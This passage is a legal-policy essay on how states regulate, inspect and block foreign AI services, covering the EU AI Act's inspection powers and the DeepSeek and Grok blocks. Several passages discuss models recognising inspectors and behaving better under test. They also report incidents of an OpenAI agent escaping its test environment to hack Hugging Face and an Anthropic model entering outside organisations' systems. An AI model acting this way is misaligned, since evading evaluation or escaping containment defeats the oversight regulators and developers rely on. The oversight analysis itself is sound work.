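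A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. According to the law firm Freshfields, the examples in guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, include offering a model through an API, a cloud service or a public online repository. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a company normally also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU. A company can do any of these things without an office or a server in Europe.

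The output rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the law by having AI systems run abroad. Suppose a firm in Paris sends job applications to a contractor outside the EU, whose AI system ranks the candidates and returns a list. Nobody has offered the system in the EU, but it has affected people there. Recital 22, in the act's introductory part, describes a similar arrangement and gives this reason for the rule.

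The recital, however, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. If the contractor wrote a report for a client in C, who forwarded it to a colleague in Paris, the article's wording could cover the contractor but the recital's would not. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out the same mismatch in an earlier text of the act. It also finds the rule much broader than the EU's data protection law, which reaches foreign companies mainly when they target people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. A court would do well to follow the recital, because the contractor can't foresee everywhere a client will send a report.

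Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. This gives regulators a contact within the EU. The representative must check that the provider has met its main obligations, keep the technical documents for ten years and cooperate with regulators. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced or influential models.

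The representative makes the provider easier to reach but doesn't put its money or machines in Europe. Friedl (2025) describes the role as an accessible point of contact, an arrangement the EU already uses in its rules on data protection and online platforms. The European Commission's *Article 22* places a similar duty on foreign providers of high-risk AI systems.

### The Chinese and South Korean rules

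China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator must notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. The article imposes no duty on the foreign company. China regulates a service run elsewhere but enforces its rules through organisations it already controls, such as its own network operators, and so stays within the limit set by the Lotus judgment.

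South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, which comes close to stating the effects principle outright. Under Article 36, an AI company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds user or revenue thresholds that the government sets by decree. The representative's duties include reporting on safety measures. If the representative breaks the law in carrying out these duties, the act treats the violation as the company's own.

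Korea's approach differs from the EU's, where the representative partly acts as a check on the provider. Korea's rule stops a provider from blaming its local agent, but the fine for failing to appoint one is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large AI company. If such a company appoints a representative anyway, it probably does so to keep its Korean customers and good relations with the government.

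### What makes a distant provider comply

State A can most easily pressure a provider that has assets or staff there, since it can seize a local bank account or question a local employee. Even if the provider has no office in A, the state may be able to collect a fine, because A's tax office owes the provider fees and A's courts could order the tax office to put them towards the fine. An executive who visits A also comes within its jurisdiction, as Demons did, but arresting people for a company's breach of a disclosure rule would be far too harsh.

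The EU relies largely on fines to enforce its rules on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (text as of July 2026), the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

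The same ceiling applies to breaking the act's rules on models, withholding information requested under Article 91, refusing access for an evaluation under Article 92, and failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested. Article 101 contains no lower tier for withholding information or access, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports one of 1% or €7.5 million. A provider that refuses to answer the Commission's questions therefore risks a fine of up to three times the percentage Christoph gives. Christoph rightly notes one advantage of the system, that the Commission imposes these fines itself instead of leaving them to 27 national regulators.

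A large fine doesn't help if nobody can collect it. Suppose the provider has a worldwide turnover of €5 billion, 20% of it profit, and earns 2% of its revenue in A and 25% in the EU. If A copied Article 101, A and the EU could each fine it up to €150 million.

| | A | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from the market | €100 million | €1,250 million |
| Annual profit from the market | €20 million | €250 million |
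| Maximum fine | €150 million | €150 million |
| Time needed to earn the fine back there | 7.5 years | About 7 months |

With no assets in either place, the provider would probably pay the EU and leave A. A can collect from a provider it can't reach only up to roughly what staying in A is worth to the company. In practice, the threat behind the fine is exclusion from the market, which is much stronger when 27 states make it together. Exclusion would also hurt A, because its tax office would have to replace the model.

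A provider can face more pressure to comply than the money at stake suggests, since it may also care about its reputation or want to avoid setting an example for other governments. In 2025, DeepSeek let its app be removed from Korean app stores after only a recommendation. It had been less accommodating towards Italy's regulator, telling it that EU law did not apply to the company.

### Is the state only setting conditions for entry?

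Governments often say that rules like these don't regulate foreign companies abroad but only set conditions for entering a market, and that a company that dislikes the conditions can stay out. This argument is good up to a point. Such conditions let A protect its residents without sending anyone into B, and B can still let the provider do as it likes everywhere else. States have long set conditions for imported goods, and Ryngaert describes how the EU and the United States use access to their markets to influence businesses far beyond their borders.

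But a state's power to exclude a provider doesn't justify every condition it might set for entry. Suppose A let the provider serve A's residents only if its model stopped discussing the war of independence with anyone in the world. This too would be a condition of entry, since the provider could refuse and leave, but it would let A's government decide what people in B and C may read.

Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders gives the argument a better limit. State A may set terms for the provider's dealings with people in A, but it needs a separate reason to regulate anything else the provider does. The war order fails this test, while the disclosure rule passes if it covers only the version that A's residents use.

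Many rules fall between these two. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the models' physical infrastructure, which could mean better locks on a data centre in Texas. The EU has an interest in this because someone who stole the model's weights there could use them to harm people in Europe. The American authorities could still reply that preventing burglary in Texas is their responsibility. The EU's position is more defensible if it accepts security measures that already satisfy American rules than if it insists on its own list of measures.

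The EU has faced objections to the reach of its laws before. It made airlines pay for the emissions of flights to and from its airports, including the parts outside European airspace. Kamminga reports that the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge by US airlines in 2011, and Ryngaert notes that the scheme provoked substantial international opposition. In 2019 the same court showed more restraint and held that the EU's "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines to remove links outside the EU.

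A provider is also less free to refuse terms when the market is large. It can decline A's terms and lose 2% of its revenue, but few large companies could easily give up Europe. Ryngaert records the criticism that rich countries use this leverage to impose their own projects on poorer ones. A company that accepts hard terms to keep a valuable market hasn't necessarily been wronged. Users in a small country have a better complaint if a company redesigns its only product for Europe, because the product they use then follows rules made by institutions in which they have no say.

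### Can a website enter a country?

A company that ships goods to A clearly enters A's market. B's provider, however, puts its chatbot on a public website, and residents of A come to it. This resembles a resident of A travelling to B to buy a book, and nobody would say that the bookseller had entered A in that case.

Ryngaert also doubts, on grounds of fairness, that a state may punish someone for posting material online merely because its residents can open the page, since the person posting can't know every criminal law in the world. Lawyers therefore often ask whether the publisher aimed the material at the country. Traditional signs include local advertising, prices in the local currency and use of the local language.

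A chatbot's ability to answer in country A's language is weak evidence that its provider meant to serve A, because a model trained on text from all over the world may do so even if nobody had A in mind. Better evidence is a contract with A's tax office, subscriptions billed to addresses in A, or the provider's choice to list its app in A's app store. A provider with 3 million users in A, a tenth of its total, can't plausibly claim it didn't know about them.

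The provider's ability to turn users away matters too. Unlike a bookseller, who rarely knows where a customer lives, a chatbot provider can check internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. If A tells the provider its rules and the provider keeps accepting users from A, it is fair to say that the provider is "entering" A. If the provider blocks users from A but 20,000 residents get in through VPNs, it has tried to stay out, and A should direct its rules at the residents instead.

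The EU puts some of this burden on the companies. When another firm builds a product on a developer's model, the developer remains responsible for the model's legal duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. This is reasonable for a company with lawyers and worldwide customers, but harder on a student in B who uploads a small model to a public repository. The commercial activity requirement and the exemptions for open-source models should protect most people in that position.

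### When two states give opposite orders

Suppose state A orders a foreign provider to delete A's residents' chats after 30 days, while the provider's home state, B, orders it to keep all chats for a year in case the police need them. A bases its order on territory and B on nationality. Neither principle outranks the other, so both orders may be lawful even though the provider can't obey both. The US CLOUD Act creates similar conflicts with other countries' privacy laws because it can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

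The provider will usually obey the state where it has its offices and staff. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data centre, and that whether a claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

A government can escalate a dispute over another state's order by adopting a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with the order. In 1996 the United States passed a law penalising foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and adopted blocking statutes, and Kamminga reports that the United States eventually suspended enforcement. Blocking statutes can make a foreign government back down, but until it does, a company subject to both laws has to break one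 of them.

The argument from governing capacity ties each state's authority to what the state needs, which suggests a better way to settle the conflict over the chats. B may need the records of people under investigation, but it has little need for a year of 3 million foreigners' chats about recipes and taxes. A wants to protect its residents' privacy and could do so while allowing exceptions for serious crimes. The provider could then delete most chats after 30 days and keep those that a court in B had named. Ryngaert notes that states have objected less than one might expect to rules with a "considerate design", which make exemptions and defer to other countries' regulations. But B has little incentive to offer A such an exception as long as the provider will put B's order first.

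## May a state inspect a model held on foreign servers?

State A's disclosure rule requires a provider in state B to publish any instruction that makes its chatbot favour one side of a political question. If the provider publishes nothing, A must inspect the service to find out whether the provider gave no such instruction or failed to disclose one. A may test the chatbot from its own territory and may make access to records and systems a condition of serving A's residents, but it may not send officers into a data centre in B unless B agrees.

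### What an inspector learns at each level of access

| Access | What the inspector can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the provider knows about the model and is willing to write down | Anything the provider never tested or left out |
| API queries | How the released service answers the inspector's questions | Behaviour the questions don't trigger, and the reasons for an answer |
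| Internal versions | How the model behaves before release, or without its filters and standing instructions | Whether users get the same model |
| Source code | How the provider trains, filters and monitors the model | What the model learned in training |
| Weights | What the model can do after retraining, and some of what happens inside it as it answers | Filters and instructions outside the model, and most of what the numbers mean |
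| Hosting infrastructure | Which version and instructions users really get, and how well the provider guards them | What the provider does with copies elsewhere |

Test questions can cheaply detect even rare slants. Suppose the chatbot slants one in every 1,000 answers about schooling, at random. An inspector who asks *n* questions has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ probability of getting at least one slanted answer, which is 63% for 1,000 questions and 95% for 3,000. But if the provider's instruction applies only to parents who mention a child's age, an inspector who never mentions one could ask a million questions and find nothing.

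The provider might also recognise the inspector and provide a version of the model that behaves better. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars until 2015, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Testing from ordinary accounts makes this harder, but it doesn't help if the model itself can detect a test.

Deeper access isn't always more useful. The instruction A is looking for is probably in the service's settings, outside the model. An inspector with access to those settings could read it in a minute, but would never see it with the weights alone. The weights are more useful for checking dangerous abilities, because an inspector who has them can retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing requests and then test whether it can write working attack software.

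If the provider has published the weights, State A's scientists can inspect the model in their own country without anyone's permission. They still wouldn't know whether the provider's chatbot runs the published version.

### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU's powers to inspect general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. If the European Commission doubts a provider's claim that its model gives hackers little help, it can start by using Article 91 of the AI Act to request technical documents, test reports and other information it needs to check compliance. Christoph calls this power the foundation of the others. Its weakness is that the documents come from the company under suspicion and won't include results for tests that nobody ran.

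If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise it. Before demanding access, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider explains its internal testing and safeguards.

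Article 92 mentions access through APIs and other technical means, "including source code", but gives little detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is more specific. Its Article 2 requires each decision to specify what access the European Commission wants, by what means and by when. The access may cover internal systems, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Inspectors may also ask to examine and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

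Inspectors may get every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation allows the Commission to ask for more. This could matter where a company has locked its own engineers out of part of a system. The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about one filter wouldn't justify a demand for the weights. A provider might object that the act mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation can't create powers the act lacks. The act's reference to other "appropriate" means is probably broad enough to cover weights, but no court has ruled on this.

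The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that would record its inspectors' work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspects. But companies also use logs to detect theft, so while they are off, the provider has to trust that nobody is misusing the inspectors' accounts. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep a log that the provider can see afterwards if something goes wrong.

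Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission can recruit outside experts through an open call or take them directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. A provider can object that an expert isn't independent, but it can't veto the appointment. Independent experts may be hard to find because many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

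Articles 8 and 9 protect business secrets once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The accused provider receives the documents behind the preliminary findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider may read the full file. If the Commission decides that a supposed secret isn't one, or that an overriding interest requires its disclosure, it must give the owner at least a week to object.

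### Is remote access an inspection abroad?

Article 2 makes no exception for servers outside the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether a state exercises its power on foreign territory when its inspector logs in from Brussels and reads files stored on a machine in Texas.

The provider's cooperation makes remote access easier to defend. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets investigators in one member state access data stored in another if someone entitled to disclose the data gives lawful and voluntary consent. The convention covers criminal investigations, so it wouldn't apply directly to an evaluation of a model. Consent is also not very voluntary if the provider gives it to avoid a large fine.

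The EU has a better argument if it treats access as a condition of entering its market. Inspection then involves the territory of the state hosting the servers no more than a foreign food regulator's request for samples from a factory there would. The argument fails if the inspectors hack into the system instead.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, finds the questions less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models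 with systemic risk received extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

Two incidents in the summer were a harder test. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it reportedly judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.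 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission had therefore used Article 91 against both companies but had not demanded access to their models under Article 92.

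If the Commission asks to inspect an unreleased model, the companies can argue that the act doesn't apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission can ask for "internal access", one of the access levels listed in the regulation, to a released model. Its claim to inspect an unreleased one is doubtful, even though an unreleased model may be the one that escapes.

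European states have a separate claim when the harm occurs on their territory. If an escaped agent broke into a server in France, French prosecutors could investigate under ordinary hacking laws, because part of the break-in happened there. They would still need American help to search a computer in California.

A staff shortage also limits the Commission. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the unit in late July. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported a few days later that the office was adding 38 people, but reports in the autumn still put the safety unit at about 40. The research group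 Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's size. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel, introduced in the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), can help, but they also have other jobs.

### Inspection by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked mainly through agreements with companies. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, though neither company was legally required to take part. The two institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development and published reports on both.

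An agreement with a company can give a state access to models that are hard to reach under the EU's act, since the company may invite testers in months before release. It also avoids any argument about jurisdiction. But the company decides how long the testers get and which version they see, and it can decline to invite them back. An institute that depends on such invitations has a reason to avoid offending the company, which is a mild form of the dependence Pettit worries about.

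Voluntary and compelled access work better together. Before the EU could compel access, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. After August, a company that receives an informal request from the EU knows that a formal one may follow if it refuses.

A state could also rely on someone else's inspection. With aircraft, states often accept the judgment of the manufacturer's home regulator. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the American regulator did. The EU's regulator also carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again. A home state's inspectors may be excellent, but they work for a government that wants its industry to do well.

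Another problem with relying on others to inspect chatbots is that they may never investigate what A wants to know. British experts could establish that a model gives little help to someone making a weapon, and A could use that result because chemistry is the same everywhere. But they are unlikely to test what the model tells parents about A's language.

### What a small state can obtain

A brings in only 2% of the provider's revenue, so the provider would probably refuse to hand over the weights. A can still run its own tests. If each question costs 2 cents, the 3,000 questions in the earlier example cost $60, and repeating them every week for a year costs $3,120. Paying people to judge the answers would cost far more, but A already has residents who know its language and schools well enough to do it.

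The tax office can get more access through its contract. Besides testing new versions and keeping records, it could ask to read every standing instruction in its own service. Providers give big customers a lot of access that they would refuse a regulator, and handling 40% of A's tax enquiries is a reasonable amount of business. But this access would not let A inspect the version that private users get.

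A needs partners to inspect that version properly. Ten states of A's size would account for 20% of the provider's revenue, close to the EU's 25%. They could hire one team and share its findings. EU members already have something similar in the Scientific Panel, since national authorities should be able to call on it for help under its rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Finland and Norway lead a wider initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Uuk also notes that the United States resists international regulation. Without the home state of the largest providers, such a body might have little to inspect.

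### Theft, secrets and export controls

The most serious objection to deep inspection is that someone might steal the weights. A stolen copy works for whoever holds it, without the provider's filters, and nobody can recall it. The risk also grows with the number of inspectors. If ten states each held a copy and each had an independent 1% annual chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

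Those figures are a stronger argument against handing out copies than against inspection. Inspectors can examine weights on site, using the provider's machines, and take nothing away. One joint team also creates less risk than ten national ones, and inspectors can start with the most limited access that could answer their question. A state that can't protect weights has a weak claim to hold them, for much the same reason that a state with nobody who can understand test records has little claim to those records.

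Providers also worry about exposing trade secrets, since source code and training methods may be worth billions to a competitor. But drug companies show regulators their manufacturing processes, and the law punishes officials who leak them. Trade secret protection applies against rivals and gives no right to withhold information from regulators. The objection is much stronger if A's government owns a rival AI company. The provider could then reasonably insist that experts from a third country inspect the model and tell A only whether it complies.

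B may also object on security grounds. An inspector could learn how to bypass a powerful model's safeguards, which would be useful to an enemy, and B's armed forces may use a version of the same model. A does not need to inspect the military version. The EU is in a weak position to dismiss B's concern, because its own AI Act leaves national security to its member states. But the concern does not justify refusing every inspection. If a model is safe enough to sell to 3 million people in A, A's government can hardly threaten B's security just by testing the version they use.

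Export controls give B's worry legal force. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, and an order like that of June 2026 against foreign access to two Anthropic models would presumably shut out foreign inspectors as well. B can best resolve that conflict by licensing the inspection, or by letting experts it trusts carry it out in B and send A the results. If B refuses both, it has no duty to give A access to the weights. A can still refuse to admit a model it can't check, but it must then accept the disadvantages of doing without it.

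### Who should read the findings

The argument from governing capacity supports access for officials. The tax office can use what it learns about the model's changes and mistakes without publishing it. Secrecy may even help, since a provider will show more to officials who keep the information confidential. But the argument supports deep access only where the risk is large and officials can't learn what they need from lighter inspection. A's officials don't need to see the weights to check the rules on home offices, for example.

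A confidential report is much less satisfactory under the argument from self-determination. If the chatbot has been steering parents away from A's language, the parents are the ones who need to know, and a report that only the ministry sees leaves them as easy to steer as before. Ministers with their own views about the schools could also publish findings that embarrass the provider when the provider disagrees with them, and withhold the rest.

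The EU's procedure fits the first argument better than the second. The implementing regulation gives an accused provider detailed rights to see the file, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's results. Some secrecy is justified, because test questions soon become useless once published, and revealing a way around the safeguards would be dangerous. Neither reason justifies keeping the finding itself secret. A's inspectors could tell the public that the provider had instructed its chatbot to discourage schooling in A's language, and quote the instruction, without revealing any code.

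## Can a state switch off a service that runs in another country?

If A's inspectors publish the instruction that steers parents away from A's language, and the provider refuses to remove it, A may want to switch the chatbot off. A can make the service hard to reach from its territory and order the provider to stop serving its residents, but the machines in B will keep serving everyone else unless the provider or B's government stops them.

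### From blocking a name to withdrawing a model

The lightest measure is to block the service's domain name. To open the chatbot's website, a browser first needs the site's numerical address, which it gets from a server called a resolver. Most people use their internet provider's resolver, so A can order providers to stop their resolvers from returning the address. This is cheap and quick, but a user can get round it in a minute or two by choosing a public resolver in their phone's settings.

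A can also make internet providers drop all traffic to the chatbot's numerical addresses. Changing the resolver then doesn't help, but a VPN does, because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. The chatbot's provider can also move to new addresses. Unrelated websites often share an address when they use an intermediary such as Cloudflare, so A might block them along with the chatbot. Italy has had this problem with Piracy Shield, its system for blocking illegal football streams. In October 2024, the system cut off part of Google Drive for several hours. *Italy stories*, by Masnick, Moody and Cushing, calls it disproportionately heavy-handed.

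A can order Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores in the country. Both companies do business there and usually comply. Store listings depend on the country of the user's account, so a VPN alone doesn't normally bring the app back. But people who already have the app can keep using it, at least until it needs an update, and everyone else can open the website.

An order to stop processing the data of A's residents reaches further because it covers the app, the website and the API. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so a provider that obeys has to block those residents. It would identify them by their apparent location, which a VPN can disguise. If the provider ignores the order, residents can use the service as before.

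The widest order requires the provider to withdraw the model from state A's market, including from other companies' products, such as a bookkeeping program that sends queries to the model. State A can act against the bookkeeping company even if it can't act against the provider, which makes this order easier to enforce among businesses. A company could still use the model through a branch in another country, and if the model is open-weight, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

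None of these measures stops the computation in B. The first three act on connections and shops. The other two work only if the provider complies, and even then they end only its service to A. A's officers are not allowed to go to B and shut the system down. The provider's home state is in a stronger position. In June 2026, for example, the United States ordered Anthropic to disable models for foreign nationals, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US orders Anthropic to disable AI models for all foreign nationals* (2026).

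### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot. According to the Garante's *IA*, a notice published with the request, the authority asked what personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, adds that the questions also covered the data used to train the system. The Garante also asked what the companies had told the people concerned if they had collected data automatically from websites.

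The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the notice announcing its order of 30 January. The authority ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and opened an investigation.

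The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), relies on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 3(2)(a) applies the law to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, and Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority limit or ban data processing. The Garante also found that the companies had failed to cooperate or appoint an EU representative, and that they stored data in China in breach of the GDPR's safeguards. Their privacy policy was available only in English and didn't explain the legal basis for each use of data.

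The Garante had a better argument than DeepSeek, which claimed to be outside Italy. DeepSeek's app had been in Italian stores until that week, and people in Italy with an account could still log in. A company that wants to stay out of a country can at least turn away the users it already has there. DeepSeek's claim had some basis, because it had just withdrawn the app and an English-only policy is weak evidence of an attempt to attract Italians.

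The Italian order against DeepSeek applies to people who are in Italy, so it covers a German tourist in Rome but not an Italian in Berlin. This keeps the order close to the territorial basis for jurisdiction, but to comply, DeepSeek would have to estimate where its users are, which means processing a little more data about them.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still opened. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", and existing users could log in normally. The companies had therefore removed the app before the order, but the Garante still had to find a way to close the rest of the service.

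Weeks after its order against DeepSeek, a company in China, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had still not managed to block the service, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The website and the installed apps still worked. The Garante had a legal basis for the order but couldn't make Italian internet providers enforce it, because Italian law provided for such blocks against piracy and illegal gambling but not for breaches of privacy. It had written to an association of smaller providers to point out the offence, and was looking to the communications regulator, Agcom, or to parliament for help.

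A similar order had worked much better in 2023. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time, made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It reopened the service about four weeks later after giving users more information and more control over their data. OpenAI complied even though it had no local assets, presumably because it wanted to keep its European customers.

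DeepSeek also became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had accused it of not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. AGCM's *PS12942* (2025) includes the commitments that a Milan law firm filed for DeepSeek that September. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that, after months of negotiation, the company agreed to reduce such errors and to launch a version of the chatbot for Italy, its first for any single country. A year earlier it had denied having any plans to enter Italy. *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek*, from the consumer advice centre ECC-Net Italia, says that DeepSeek also made data-protection commitments before its service was reinstated, though people with accounts had been able to use it even after the Garante's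 order.

### The blocks on Grok

In late 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Some of the images showed children. Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok in January 2026.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
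| Government announced its end | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Main reason | Sexual deepfakes made from residents' photos | Obscene images, and X's reliance on users to report them | Sexual deepfakes and the danger to women and minors |
| Company's commitments | Stronger safeguards, limits on some features, tighter policies, a procedure for incidents | Confirmation that the required safeguards were in place | No image manipulation that could produce deepfakes, and no pornography |
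| Terms afterwards | Continuing checks, with a new block if X broke its promises | Continuing monitoring | Continuing monitoring |

Malaysia's communications regulator demanded changes from X and xAI before it blocked Grok. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that the regulator sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards against images that broke Malaysian law. X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting such images. The regulator objected that this did not address the risks in the tool's design, and it blocked Grok two days after the second reply. It called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

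Indonesia blocked Grok a day before Malaysia did, using a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Its communications minister called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that officials had found no effective safeguards against making pornography from Indonesians' photos. The Philippine telecommunications regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

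A determined user could get round such blocks with a VPN. Grok was also built into X, and the governments were restricting only the chatbot, not the whole social network. Because X's traffic is encrypted, an internet provider can't easily tell a request to Grok from other activity on X. To block Grok there, a government needs X's help or has to block X for everybody.

The blocks also couldn't stop people in other countries from making the images. Someone in Australia could still upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta, ask Grok to undress her and post the result where her colleagues would see it. Indonesia's block gave her some protection by making this harder for people in Indonesia.

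### Did the blocks work as barriers or as pressure?

All three governments lifted their blocks after the company made commitments, which suggests the blocks were useful for bargaining. On 26 January, Indonesia's minister said Grok would remain blocked while the ministry awaited confirmation of compliance (The Star, *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance*, 2026). X then sent a letter setting out its plans. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

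The timing in Malaysia supports the same conclusion. Before the block, X had mainly offered to rely on user reports. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026) reports that X's representatives met the ministry and the regulator ten days after the block, and that the regulator restored access two days later because X had confirmed that the required safeguards were working. The companies were willing to talk to governments even while xAI's press address was sending the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to journalists.

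But the companies were under pressure from many other places. X had limited Grok's image tools to paying users in early January. On 12 January Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, and the EU, India and France were also examining Grok. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer let any user edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It would also stop generating such images in places where they were illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported. Kurtenbach (2026) writes in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that the announcement followed a global backlash that included bans and warnings. The blocks were part of that backlash, but X might well have made the change without them.

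The Philippines is a better test because its block began two days after X's announcement. xAI then agreed to remove Grok's pornographic and deepfake features "for the local market", according to The Sun Malaysia's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes*. This promise went further than the worldwide change and came within five days of the block. It's harder to tell whether users noticed a difference. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that officials carried out a technical assessment and were satisfied, but relied on information from xAI. Malaysia's regulator didn't say what safeguards X had introduced, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Both governments could have published simple tests, using photos of adults who had agreed to take part.

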